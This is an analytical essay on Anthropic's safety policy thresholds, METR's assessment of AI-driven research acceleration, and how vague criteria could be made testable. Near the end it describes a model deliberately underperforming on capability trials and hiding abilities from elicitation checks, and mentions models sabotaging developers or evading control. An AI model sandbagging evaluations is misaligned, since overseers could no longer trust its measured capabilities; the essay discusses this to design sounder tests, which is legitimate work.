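On 5 November, METR published a second document about how fast Anthropic was progressing by the autumn. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

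METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this conclusion, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many test results. Since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

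Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own claim covered only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that such tasks have clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. He also notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next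 year.

A criterion is operational if two independent assessors would report the same result. Anthropic's threshold of "double" contains a number but doesn't meet that test. The policy doesn't name an index, a period or a method of analysis, and a single team with the same data could get 1.1 or 2.9 depending on its method.

The cause of the speed-up matters as well as its size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. That share would easily satisfy the requirement that automation plausibly account for much of a doubling, but it makes the doubling harder to reach. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives 1.6, so progress is well short of double the rate expected without AI. The same calculation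 gives about 2 only near the top of METR's interval, at 2.8.

METR thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and Anthropic said much the same about the whole year. If the fast stretch lasted for three generations of models, an assessor could therefore argue that 2025 counts as progress made without significant help from AI. That would raise the historical baseline, and Anthropic would have to double an already unusually high rate to reach the threshold. An assessor who gave AI more of the credit for 2025 would leave the year out of the baseline and conclude that Anthropic was much closer to the threshold.

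Outsiders cannot settle these questions because they cannot see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about the speed of AI progress, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same explanation. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list what it could not discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the questions.

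### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. In the original version, dated 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Zinner followed the passage through two amendments. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had happened to it before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It still said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

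On 10 November, Anthropic deleted that statement and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, and not on anything it had observed in current ones.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. The two statements are compatible because the threshold has, since April, included a test of the overall pace of progress, which no single model has to pass, and the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect".

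Anthropic read its threshold broadly by relying on that last word. It could have waited for the test scores, where METR's best estimate was still a little under two. But as Zinner explains, waiting would have defeated the purpose of the threshold, because the scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over.

A forecast is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not discuss because of redactions.

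The determination may also have served the company's interests. The prospectus was written for potential shareholders, some of whom would see AI that speeds up AI research as a reason to buy. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews on the 2 November amendment, observed that such disclosures support Anthropic's claim to a technical lead while warning investors that new safety constraints might follow. A company can also be sued for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, whereas its safety policy is voluntary. Anthropic may have disclosed the determination more because of this legal risk than because of its policy, and METR's findings had appeared only five days earlier.

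### What meeting the threshold requires

Under version 2.2, a model that reached AI R&D-5 in 2025 would have needed, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing it. Anthropic had promised to specify the safeguards before training or deploying any such model.

In version 3.4 comparable security appears only among the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unless other developers do the same. Its reason is that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. What it plans to do regardless of its competitors is more modest:

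- run ambitious and possibly unconventional research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by the models themselves
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
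- report on all of this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Anthropic had started some of this work before the determination, including the security research projects, whose launch it announced in April. The logging plan responds to a danger Anthropic described in the prospectus, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of the work. The policy sets no deadline for finishing any of these measures once Anthropic meets the threshold.

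The wording also leaves room to argue about whether some duties have started. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that its rate of progress had met the threshold, but it did not name a model that had. Read literally, the policy might therefore not require the review yet. That position would be awkward for Anthropic, which has already let METR review two of its reports on this subject.

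The same phrase appears in a promise to delay development. If Anthropic has built or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A determination based on future models nearly meets the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet because Anthropic would need clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers were all well behind.

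Anthropic did not announce new safeguards with the determination. It wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. In the 2 November amendment, it had said that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering a change to the policy to preserve human control. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but the current version was still 3.4, and the threshold had not changed since July.

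## Thresholds and exclusions that Anthropic rewrote near the point of use

Anthropic settled the current wording of its automated-research threshold four months before announcing that it had met the threshold. Critics have accused the company of much tighter timing in three other cases. In May 2025, it relaxed a security standard eight days before putting it into force. In April 2026, it published a risk analysis that may have been due weeks earlier, depending on what "publicly deploy" means. In May 2026, it rewrote a weapons threshold two days before publishing its assessment of a new model.

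### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that might significantly help novices make weapons needed protection against misuse by customers and against theft of its weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The company called these two sets of protections the ASL-3 standards. The security standard, which covered theft, listed the attackers Anthropic had to be able to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, though a footnote limited what the company promised about employees.

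In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, Anthropic promised to guard against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, from 14 May, it promised to guard against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Under the old footnote, an employee fell outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and under a government's control, but under the new one they had only to be sophisticated or under a government's control.

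Anthropic also gave "sophisticated" an unusual meaning. The word now covers any insider, however unskilled, who has access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. This is easier to apply than "highly sophisticated", because two people with the same access records would mostly agree on who falls outside the standard. But Anthropic gained this clarity by excluding more people, and it did not explain which systems count. The list of attackers still included "internal employees", so a reader who skipped the footnote would not have noticed the change.

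Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its website and gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the danger from novices depends on many people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job, it argued that the main danger is an AI system sabotaging its developer from inside. The argument about novices is reasonable. But if theft hardly matters at AI R&D-4, it is unclear why the policy required any model at that threshold to meet the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft.

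On 23 May, the day after Anthropic announced that the ASL-3 protections were in force, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused the company in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He guessed that a large share of its technical staff might have the kind of access that now put them outside the standard. He added that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own employees may not be able to stop the criminal gangs on the list either. He suspected that Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old standard, since otherwise it had little reason to change it, but he allowed that temporary measures might have kept the company compliant. Outsiders could not tell, because Anthropic had not disclosed how many people the new exclusion covered.

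The exclusion may also reach beyond Anthropic's staff. When a critic later asked about theft by people at the cloud companies whose computers run Claude, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the May amendment dealt with the concern. The critic, like everyone he had discussed it with, had taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Another Anthropic employee understood the exclusion more narrowly, saying the standard still covered partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights.

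Anthropic was more cautious with the weapons threshold itself. It had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help novices make weapons, but it could not rule this out either. It therefore followed its policy's rule for doubtful cases, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) restates, and released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. According to the same report, Anthropic had started preparing these protections before it had a model that needed them. Greenblatt himself thought that comparable models from OpenAI and Google were about as likely to have reached the threshold and had much weaker protections.

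Within about a week, Anthropic both chose stricter requirements for its model when it was unsure they were needed and relaxed part of those requirements. OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when it rated Astra as Critical and then judged its own safeguards sufficient.

### Early access to Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a new model's dangers between regular Risk Reports if it chose to "publicly deploy" the model and the model was significantly more capable than those in the latest report. The policy did not define "publicly deploy". For a model in use only inside the company, Anthropic had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

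Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on the day version 3.0 took effect. Some weeks later it gave early access to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a programme in which outside organisations use the model to find security flaws in software. On 7 April it announced the model, extended the programme to about 40 more organisations and published its risk analysis. It did not offer the model to the general public.

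A critic argued that the analysis was late. In its documents of 7 April, Anthropic appeared to treat the release to selected organisations as triggering the duty to publish. The critic reasoned that if access for those 40 organisations counted as public deployment, so did access for the launch partners, whose software runs across much of the internet. On that reasoning, the analysis was due when the first partner got the model.

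The best reply came from another reader, who did not work at Anthropic. He argued that a company deploys a model publicly when members of the public can use it, and nobody could simply sign up for Mythos Preview. He thought the duty had therefore not arisen even by 7 April, and that anything in the documents suggesting otherwise was probably careless drafting. The critic accepted that this was a reasonable reading but thought it left an awkward gap, since the policy had rules for internal models and public ones but none for a model that outside companies were already using. Someone else in the discussion had lost patience with such defences and thought Anthropic should stop making ambiguous promises if it did not want people to hold it to ones it never meant to make.

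Few people would call a private arrangement with selected companies "public", so the ordinary meaning of the word favours Anthropic. But the rule's purpose supports the critic, since it is presumably meant to let outsiders learn about a model's dangers by the time those dangers can reach them, and the partners had the model weeks before the analysis appeared. Anthropic's own summaries of the rule also support the critic. In April it said the duty applies when it releases a much more capable model, without specifying a public release, and in May its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also left out the condition that the model be publicly deployed. Anthropic probably kept its promise as most people would read it. But if its April documents meant what they appeared to mean, it needs to distinguish the launch partners from the next 40 organisations, and it would struggle to defend that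 distinction.

The 30-day rule gives weaker grounds for criticism. The analysis appeared 42 days after Anthropic began using the model, but the 30 days ran from a determination by Anthropic, so the analysis was on time if Anthropic made that determination on 8 March or later. The policy set no deadline for the determination. Anthropic could also argue that the rule did not apply. It judged the risk of the model acting against its developers to be very low, though higher than for earlier models, and whether that is a "significant" extra risk depends on whether one considers the size of the risk or the increase. Like the sixty-day limit on undeclared wars, the 30-day limit did little to restrain the party it applied to, because that party decided when the count began.

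Anthropic does not seem to have answered the critic publicly. In version 2.2 of the policy, it said it would try to clear up any unintended ambiguity in the next update, but it dropped that commitment from version 3.0. When it revised the publication rule in version 3.3, on 26 May, it still did not define "publicly deploy" or set a date for the determination. The rule in the current version, 3.4, requires less than it did in February. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including those it discussed only in a system card. For internal models, the duty now depends only on risks from misalignment and automated research, whereas in February it also depended on risks from weapons.

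### The threshold for novel weapons

In version 3.3 Anthropic also replaced its second weapons threshold, which concerns new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic. It did not change the basic threshold, which concerns novices and known weapons.

| Part of the definition | Before 26 May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 | Models that meet this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Fewer |
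| How much of the work | "create/obtain and deploy" | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | Fewer |
| Whom it helps | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
| What the team would otherwise need | Not specified | One of perhaps a few hundred "world-leading specialists" | Fewer |
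| Size of the harm | "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | More |
| What to compare the model with | Not specified | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | More, if the alternative is today's models |

The change from help to substitution matters most. Suppose a team already includes a leading specialist, and a model cuts the team's work from five years to one. The old wording covered this case because the help is significant. The new wording probably doesn't cover it, because the model hasn't replaced anyone the team would have had to recruit. Anthropic had reason to take such cases seriously, because it wrote in the Opus 4.8 system card that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already have expertise.

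The required harm moved in the opposite direction. A weapon that could cause a second pandemic as bad as COVID-19 was not harmful enough under the old wording, but it is under the new wording. A model that could stand in for a leading specialist on a weapon no worse than COVID-19 would therefore meet the new definition but not the old one, so Zvi Mowshowitz is not quite right to call the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*.

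Mowshowitz is probably right that the threshold became harder to meet overall. Anthropic wrote into the definition that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to such weapons. He replies that it is one barrier among many, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier scientists. If so, a model could make an attack much more likely without being able to replace a world-leading expert, and it would not meet the threshold.

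Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had changed the text to "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card, it went further and called the change "a clarification", arguing that its earlier reasons for finding models below the old threshold would also put them below the new one. But that would be true if Anthropic had simply raised the threshold, since a model below one threshold is also below any higher one. To show that it had only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would need to show that a model below the new one is also below the old one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent commentary, similarly notes that Opus 4.8's failure to reach the new threshold does not show whether it had reached the old one.

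A similar threshold that Anthropic defined in 2025, before it had this model to assess, gives the company some support. That threshold, for state weapons programmes, was enabling a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to approximate a world-class programme, which is close to the idea of substituting for rare experts. However, the 2025 threshold could also be met by "substantially accelerating existing processes", and the 2026 rewrite leaves out that kind of help.

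Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card is dated 28 May. The change doesn't appear to have been needed to keep the model below the threshold, because Anthropic judged it weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which it had found to be below the threshold in April under the old wording.

That reasoning has gaps. Anthropic's weapons tests on Opus 4.8 were all automated, with no expert testers or volunteer trials. The model also beat Mythos Preview on one measure relevant to novel weapons, which the company judged unimportant. But the timing is less suspicious here than in the insider case. Anthropic also had less to avoid, because meeting the threshold would have required it to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

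The rewrite may matter more for later models. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having the abilities in the basic weapons threshold but not those in the novel weapons threshold. That finding alone does not show how Anthropic would have classified the model under the old wording.

### Published changes and secret opinions

The Office of Legal Counsel kept its 2002 reading of "severe" secret, so the public could not object to it for nearly two years. Anthropic changed its wording openly. Its website links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and Greenblatt criticised the new insider footnote nine days after it took effect. Publishing changes prevents a company from deceiving people who rely on a rule it has privately abandoned. It also lets others examine the company's reasons and find the weak ones.

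But people have to notice the change. Mowshowitz, who works through Anthropic's system cards at length, missed version 3.3 until he read about it in the Opus 4.8 card. A company's own summary can also leave out what matters. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Its website mentioned the looser replacement but not the dropped commitment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this in May 2025, but had to add a clarification that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the page, did discuss the change. For version 3.0, the largest revision, the website links to an explanation but no marked-up copy, though one would not have helped readers much with a complete rewrite.

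Anthropic also gives less notice of policy changes than it used to. In version 2.2 it promised to publish changes before they took effect, but since version 3.0 it may publish them on the same day, which leaves critics no chance to object before the new rule is in force. The Defense Department has to publish any revision of its interrogation manual 30 days in advance. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the amendments and also make the final decisions about models. The board must approve the amendments, but nothing in the policy stops the company from changing a threshold while it is testing a model.

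A redline shows changes to the text, but not changes in how the text is interpreted. In the Mythos dispute, Anthropic did not have to amend anything, because a convenient reading of "publicly" would have been enough. US government lawyers likewise narrowed the definition of torture in 2002 by reinterpreting the existing text. A redline also leaves out facts that a critic would need, such as how many employees can access the weights.

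Publicity also works only if it embarrasses someone into changing course. Goldsmith could not defend the organ-failure opinion, so he decided to withdraw it a week after the *Washington Post* first reported on it. Anthropic has not restored the earlier wording in any of these cases. It has been under much less pressure to do so, because its published reasons for the changes are at least partly persuasive.

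## What fixed criteria would look like, and the case against them

Anthropic could move its thresholds with a footnote or a new definition because people can reasonably read the wording in more than one way. The obvious remedy is to replace such wording with tests that two people would score the same way. Lawyers have long argued about this remedy, and some of the best arguments are against it.

### Rules and standards

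Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which fixes in advance what people must do, and a standard, which leaves some of that for whoever applies it to decide later. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two mainly as a question of cost. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to do the research beforehand. A standard costs less to write, but everyone who wants to obey it has to work out what it requires, and so does the judge afterwards. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law when they can find out at low cost what it requires.

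By this reasoning, capability thresholds seem poorly suited to rules. A dozen or so companies apply them, a few times a year each, to models that change every few months, so a rule would take work to write and apply to few decisions. But a standard saves work only if the people interpreting it are trying to get it right. A developer knows much better than any outsider what its model can do and what the safeguards would cost, and a standard lets it use that knowledge in its own favour.

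The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why no rule can settle everything beforehand. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. It plainly covers cars and buses. It may or may not cover a child's electric toy car, because its makers never thought about toy cars and so never decided how much quiet to give up for children. Hart called this "open texture". He thought lawmakers could not avoid it, because they don't know which cases will arise, and until a case does, they don't know exactly what they want. If they insist on an exact rule, they settle such cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

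Hart was just as critical of lawyers who pretend that a term means the same thing in every law that contains it, a view he mocked as the "heaven of concepts". The lawyers of 2002 reasoned in much this way when they took their definition of "severe pain" from health-benefits laws.

He did think fixed rules work well in some areas. One is killing, where hardly anything else about the situation outweighs the death. Another is the rule of the road, where it matters much more that everyone keeps to the same side than which side the law picks.

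### Waldron's objection

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thought that asking for an exact definition of torture could be a sign of bad faith. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2004), written in the months after the organ-failure opinion became public, he found "something creepy and uncouth" in the search for a precise definition on behalf of people who wanted "a determinate envelope to push".

The usual argument for precise criminal laws is that vague ones lead cautious people to give up some of their rightful liberty by avoiding anything that might be illegal. Waldron accepted this for private citizens. But he argued that the ban on torture binds governments first, and that people set up governments to protect liberty, not so that governments could enjoy it themselves. Individual interrogators have a better claim to a clear warning, since they can go to prison. Even so, he thought, someone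 who is already setting dogs on prisoners knows he is taking a huge risk and can't complain of being surprised.

Waldron's test was whether the person asking has a legitimate interest in going right up to the line. A taxpayer who wants to know exactly how much he can deduct has one, and so does a driver who wants to know the speed limit. But Waldron wrote that "there are some scales one really shouldn't be on." A husband who asks how far he can push his wife around before it counts as domestic violence has no legitimate interest in going up to the line, and neither does a professor who wants to know how much he can flirt with his students.

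One could object that interrogation always involves pressure, so an interrogator has to be somewhere on the scale. Waldron replied that there are different kinds of pressure. A court can threaten a reluctant witness with penalties, and cross-examination can be gruelling, but neither uses pain to break the witness's will. The 2002 lawyers wanted a line on a scale of cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, which the Convention Against Torture also prohibits.

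He also thought "severe" was the wrong sort of word to measure because, like "unreasonable" in the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, it is partly a value judgement. He made an exception for "prolonged" because it is about time. He had doubts about "months or even years", but he saw nothing improper in trying to specify a length.

AI developers are mostly closer to the driver than to the husband. Skill in biology or in finding software flaws has good uses, so a company building a more skilled model has a legitimate reason to ask when it must add safeguards. But part of the objection still holds, because a developer that knows the exact test score that triggers safeguards can aim just below it.

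### Who draws a vague line

When a law leaves a line vague, somebody still has to draw it. Congress gave the lawyers of 2002 no measure of severe pain, and instead of keeping their distance, they made up a measure and kept it secret. *Coercion's Common Threads*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the indeterminate terms in the federal torture laws make those laws less effective and led to long disputes inside the executive branch. The article looks for a remedy in state laws on domestic violence. Waldron had used domestic violence as his example of a line nobody should ask for, but state legislatures have had to define it because prosecutors need a defined offense to charge.

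Waldron's argument is strongest where an independent court makes the final decision. A violent husband who is unsure of the law may be careful because the judge could rule against him. The CIA took its doubts to the OLC, which resolved them. Vagueness deters people if somebody else will interpret the rule, but AI developers mostly interpret their own danger thresholds.

### The numbers already in law

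New York and California have put numbers into their AI laws. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature rewrote the act to follow California's Senate Bill 53, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

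| Source | What is fixed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage; 10^26 computing operations; $500 million of revenue | Whether a model would "materially contribute"; the developer's own capability thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures; 72 hours to report an incident | The same, and what counts as "meaningful" human oversight |
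| EU code of practice | At least one risk tier above the developer's current model | Where the tiers lie |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

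Any two coroners would agree on whether more than fifty people had died, but they might disagree on whether the model played a material part in the deaths. A death count also can't be used to assess a model that hasn't hurt anybody yet, which is the kind of model a capability threshold is for.

The choice of fifty is also fairly arbitrary. The earlier version of New York's law set the figure at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Waldron illustrated how arbitrary numbers can be with the story of Abraham, who pleaded with God to spare Sodom for the sake of fifty righteous people and then bargained him down to ten.

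The computing figure comes closer to an operational criterion. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, notes that New York's computing and revenue figures match California's. Two engineers with the training logs would get nearly the same total, though they might disagree about whether to count the computing used to produce training data.

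But the figure will become outdated as algorithms improve. If they kept becoming 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.6 × 10^25 next year and 1.3 × 10^25 the year after. A developer could then build an equally capable model that the law did not cover. The EU's AI Act of 2024 used a figure ten times lower, but at the same rate the training needed for such a model would fall below that figure too in a little over two years.

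These numbers determine which companies and models the laws cover and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Both New York and California let developers decide how capable a model must be before it needs safeguards, so "significantly help" is as open to interpretation as before.

Some of New York's definitions are more useful than its numbers. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That definition would have made the argument over early access to Mythos Preview much shorter, because the launch partners were third parties using the model to find flaws in software. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from when the developer determines that one has occurred, or from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting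 off its determination, which was possible under Anthropic's 30-day rule. The legislature also excluded information that people can find in "substantially similar form" elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself a general AI model, so a developer can't use the exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more to the developer. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk for their models, mainly by capability, and at least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached. But each developer chooses where its tiers lie, so two developers' tiers could all be measurable and still differ widely.

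### Anthropic's experience with fixed terms

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, contained more numbers than the present one. The company had to test its models at least every three months, and the tests had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published four shortfalls.

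Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it considered better, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. Some of its tests left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". Anthropic judged that none of this had put anybody at more than minimal risk.

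A three-day delay is trivial, but because the deadline was fixed, nobody could dispute that the tests were late, and Anthropic reported the delay itself. A company that misreads a vague term like "significantly" may never find out, and its critics can't prove the mistake.

Anthropic then loosened the terms. It doubled the interval to six months so that teams would not rush their tests, which is a sensible reason, but doubling is a large correction for an overrun of about 3 percent. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" and stopped specifying its tests in advance. It concluded from the review that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. Better tracking would probably have been enough to deal with the three-day overrun.

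Anthropic was right to drop the sixfold buffer, which was a worse rule than the interval. Nobody knew how to measure the buffer, despite its exact-sounding number, so two assessors could not have agreed on whether a model had that much room left.

### The case for flexibility

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it gave part of the reason, writing that tests fixed in advance may miss a new danger or set off the safeguards long before a model is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. It has since found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models are "overly rigid" too.

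A test also can no longer show which new models are more dangerous once they all get full marks, as Astra did on a public hacking test.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has argued that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. He wrote that he would never have agreed that the early policies would change only in their details. One critic replied that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

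Both have a point. Karnofsky's argument is a good one against fixing a test for ten years, but it is much weaker against fixing one for the next model, a few months ahead, and deciding beforehand what happens if the result is unclear.

### A draft for one threshold

Anthropic's basic weapons threshold, which depends on "significantly help", could be rewritten along these lines. The figures in the draft are invented.

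| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Test | A harmless laboratory project, which an outside laboratory sets and keeps secret until the trial |
| Population | 1,000 volunteers with undergraduate degrees in biology or chemistry and no paid laboratory experience |
| Baseline | A random half use the model and the internet; the other half use the internet with no generative AI |
| Pass mark | The model adds 10 percentage points to the share of volunteers who finish the project |
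| Margin for error | A model is below the threshold only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is under 10 points |
| Expiry | The result covers one version of the model and lasts six months |
| Default | Without a valid trial and a clear result, the model counts as meeting the threshold |

Suppose the laboratory sets a project that 100 of the 500 volunteers without the model finish. The model is then below the threshold only if at most 124 of the 500 volunteers with the model finish. At 124, the measured gain is 4.8 points, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just under 10. If one more volunteer finishes, the upper end rises just above 10 and the model needs safeguards.

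The trial would sometimes give the wrong result. A model that made no difference would score above the line about 3 times in 100, and one that really added ten points would score below it about as often. A model that really added five points would have roughly even odds of landing on either side. Using more volunteers would narrow the range of effects for which the result depends largely on chance, but the trial would cost more.

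The margin for error makes a small trial count against the developer, whereas a small trial would help the developer if "significantly" meant statistically significant. If each group had only 50 volunteers and 10 in each group finished, the interval for the difference between the groups would extend to nearly 16 percentage points, so a model that gave no measurable help would still count as over the line.

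Ten points is an arbitrary figure, like Hart's rule of the road, and a committee could argue for eight or fifteen. But a somewhat wrong pass mark that everybody knows in advance is probably better than letting a developer choose the right one after seeing the results.

The default matters more than the pass mark, because only a developer that wants to be excused from the safeguards has to pay for the trial. A company that finds recruiting a thousand volunteers too slow or too expensive can put the safeguards in place and release its model, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule the danger out. This caution partly burdens users, since filters against weapons questions also block some legitimate chemistry and biology.

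### Ways round the draft

A developer that wanted to stay below the line could submit a version of the model that refuses anything resembling laboratory advice, so the draft would need to require a version with its refusals switched off. The developer could also run the trial repeatedly and report only the result most favorable to it. A model that adds ten points has about a 3 percent chance of passing a single trial by luck, but about a 26 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. The laboratory should therefore register each trial publicly beforehand and count only the first.

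Paying volunteers badly is a subtler problem, because few may finish the task with or without the model. If 2 percent finish without the model and 5 percent with it, the model has more than doubled their chances, but the gain of three percentage points is too small to cross the threshold. The draft could void any trial in which fewer than 15 percent of the group without the model finished, and the model would still count as over the threshold after a void trial.

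A model that deliberately does badly, as Astra could when OpenAI's researchers told it to, is harder to guard against. If it recognised the trial, it could give the volunteers slightly wrong instructions, and the result would look like a lack of ability. Testers can train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and see whether its performance jumps, which would suggest that it had the ability all along. But a model might hide its ability from that check too, so someone would have to decide whether to believe the result. Even if the draft puts the burden of proof on the developer, someone still has to judge how much proof is enough.

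Worn-out tests are a smaller problem than the argument about them suggests, because a threshold test only has to show which side of the line a model is on. If every new model adds more than ten points, they all need the safeguards, and nobody needs a harder test until the next threshold is in question. The baseline will become harder to reproduce, though, as it gets more difficult to find young graduates who learned chemistry without AI, or an internet without it.

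The draft could also miss the danger. A future model might not need a novice to do the lab work, because it could run automated laboratory equipment or hire a contractor. A trial that measures how well volunteers do at a bench would not detect this danger, which nobody thought of, just as nobody thought of the harmless electric toy car.

Fixed criteria also wouldn't work for every threshold. They suit hacking, because testers can fix a set of targets in advance, but they are much less suited to Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress. Even if the company fixed the method of analysis so that its assessors all got the same figure, that figure might be wrong.

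### Rules of procedure

Since some judgement will remain, it matters how people are allowed to exercise it. The simplest rule would forbid developers from changing a threshold once they had begun testing a model. This would have stopped Anthropic from rewriting its novel weapons threshold two days before it published its assessment of Opus 4.8. But large developers nearly always have some model under test, so it would also stop them from correcting real mistakes.

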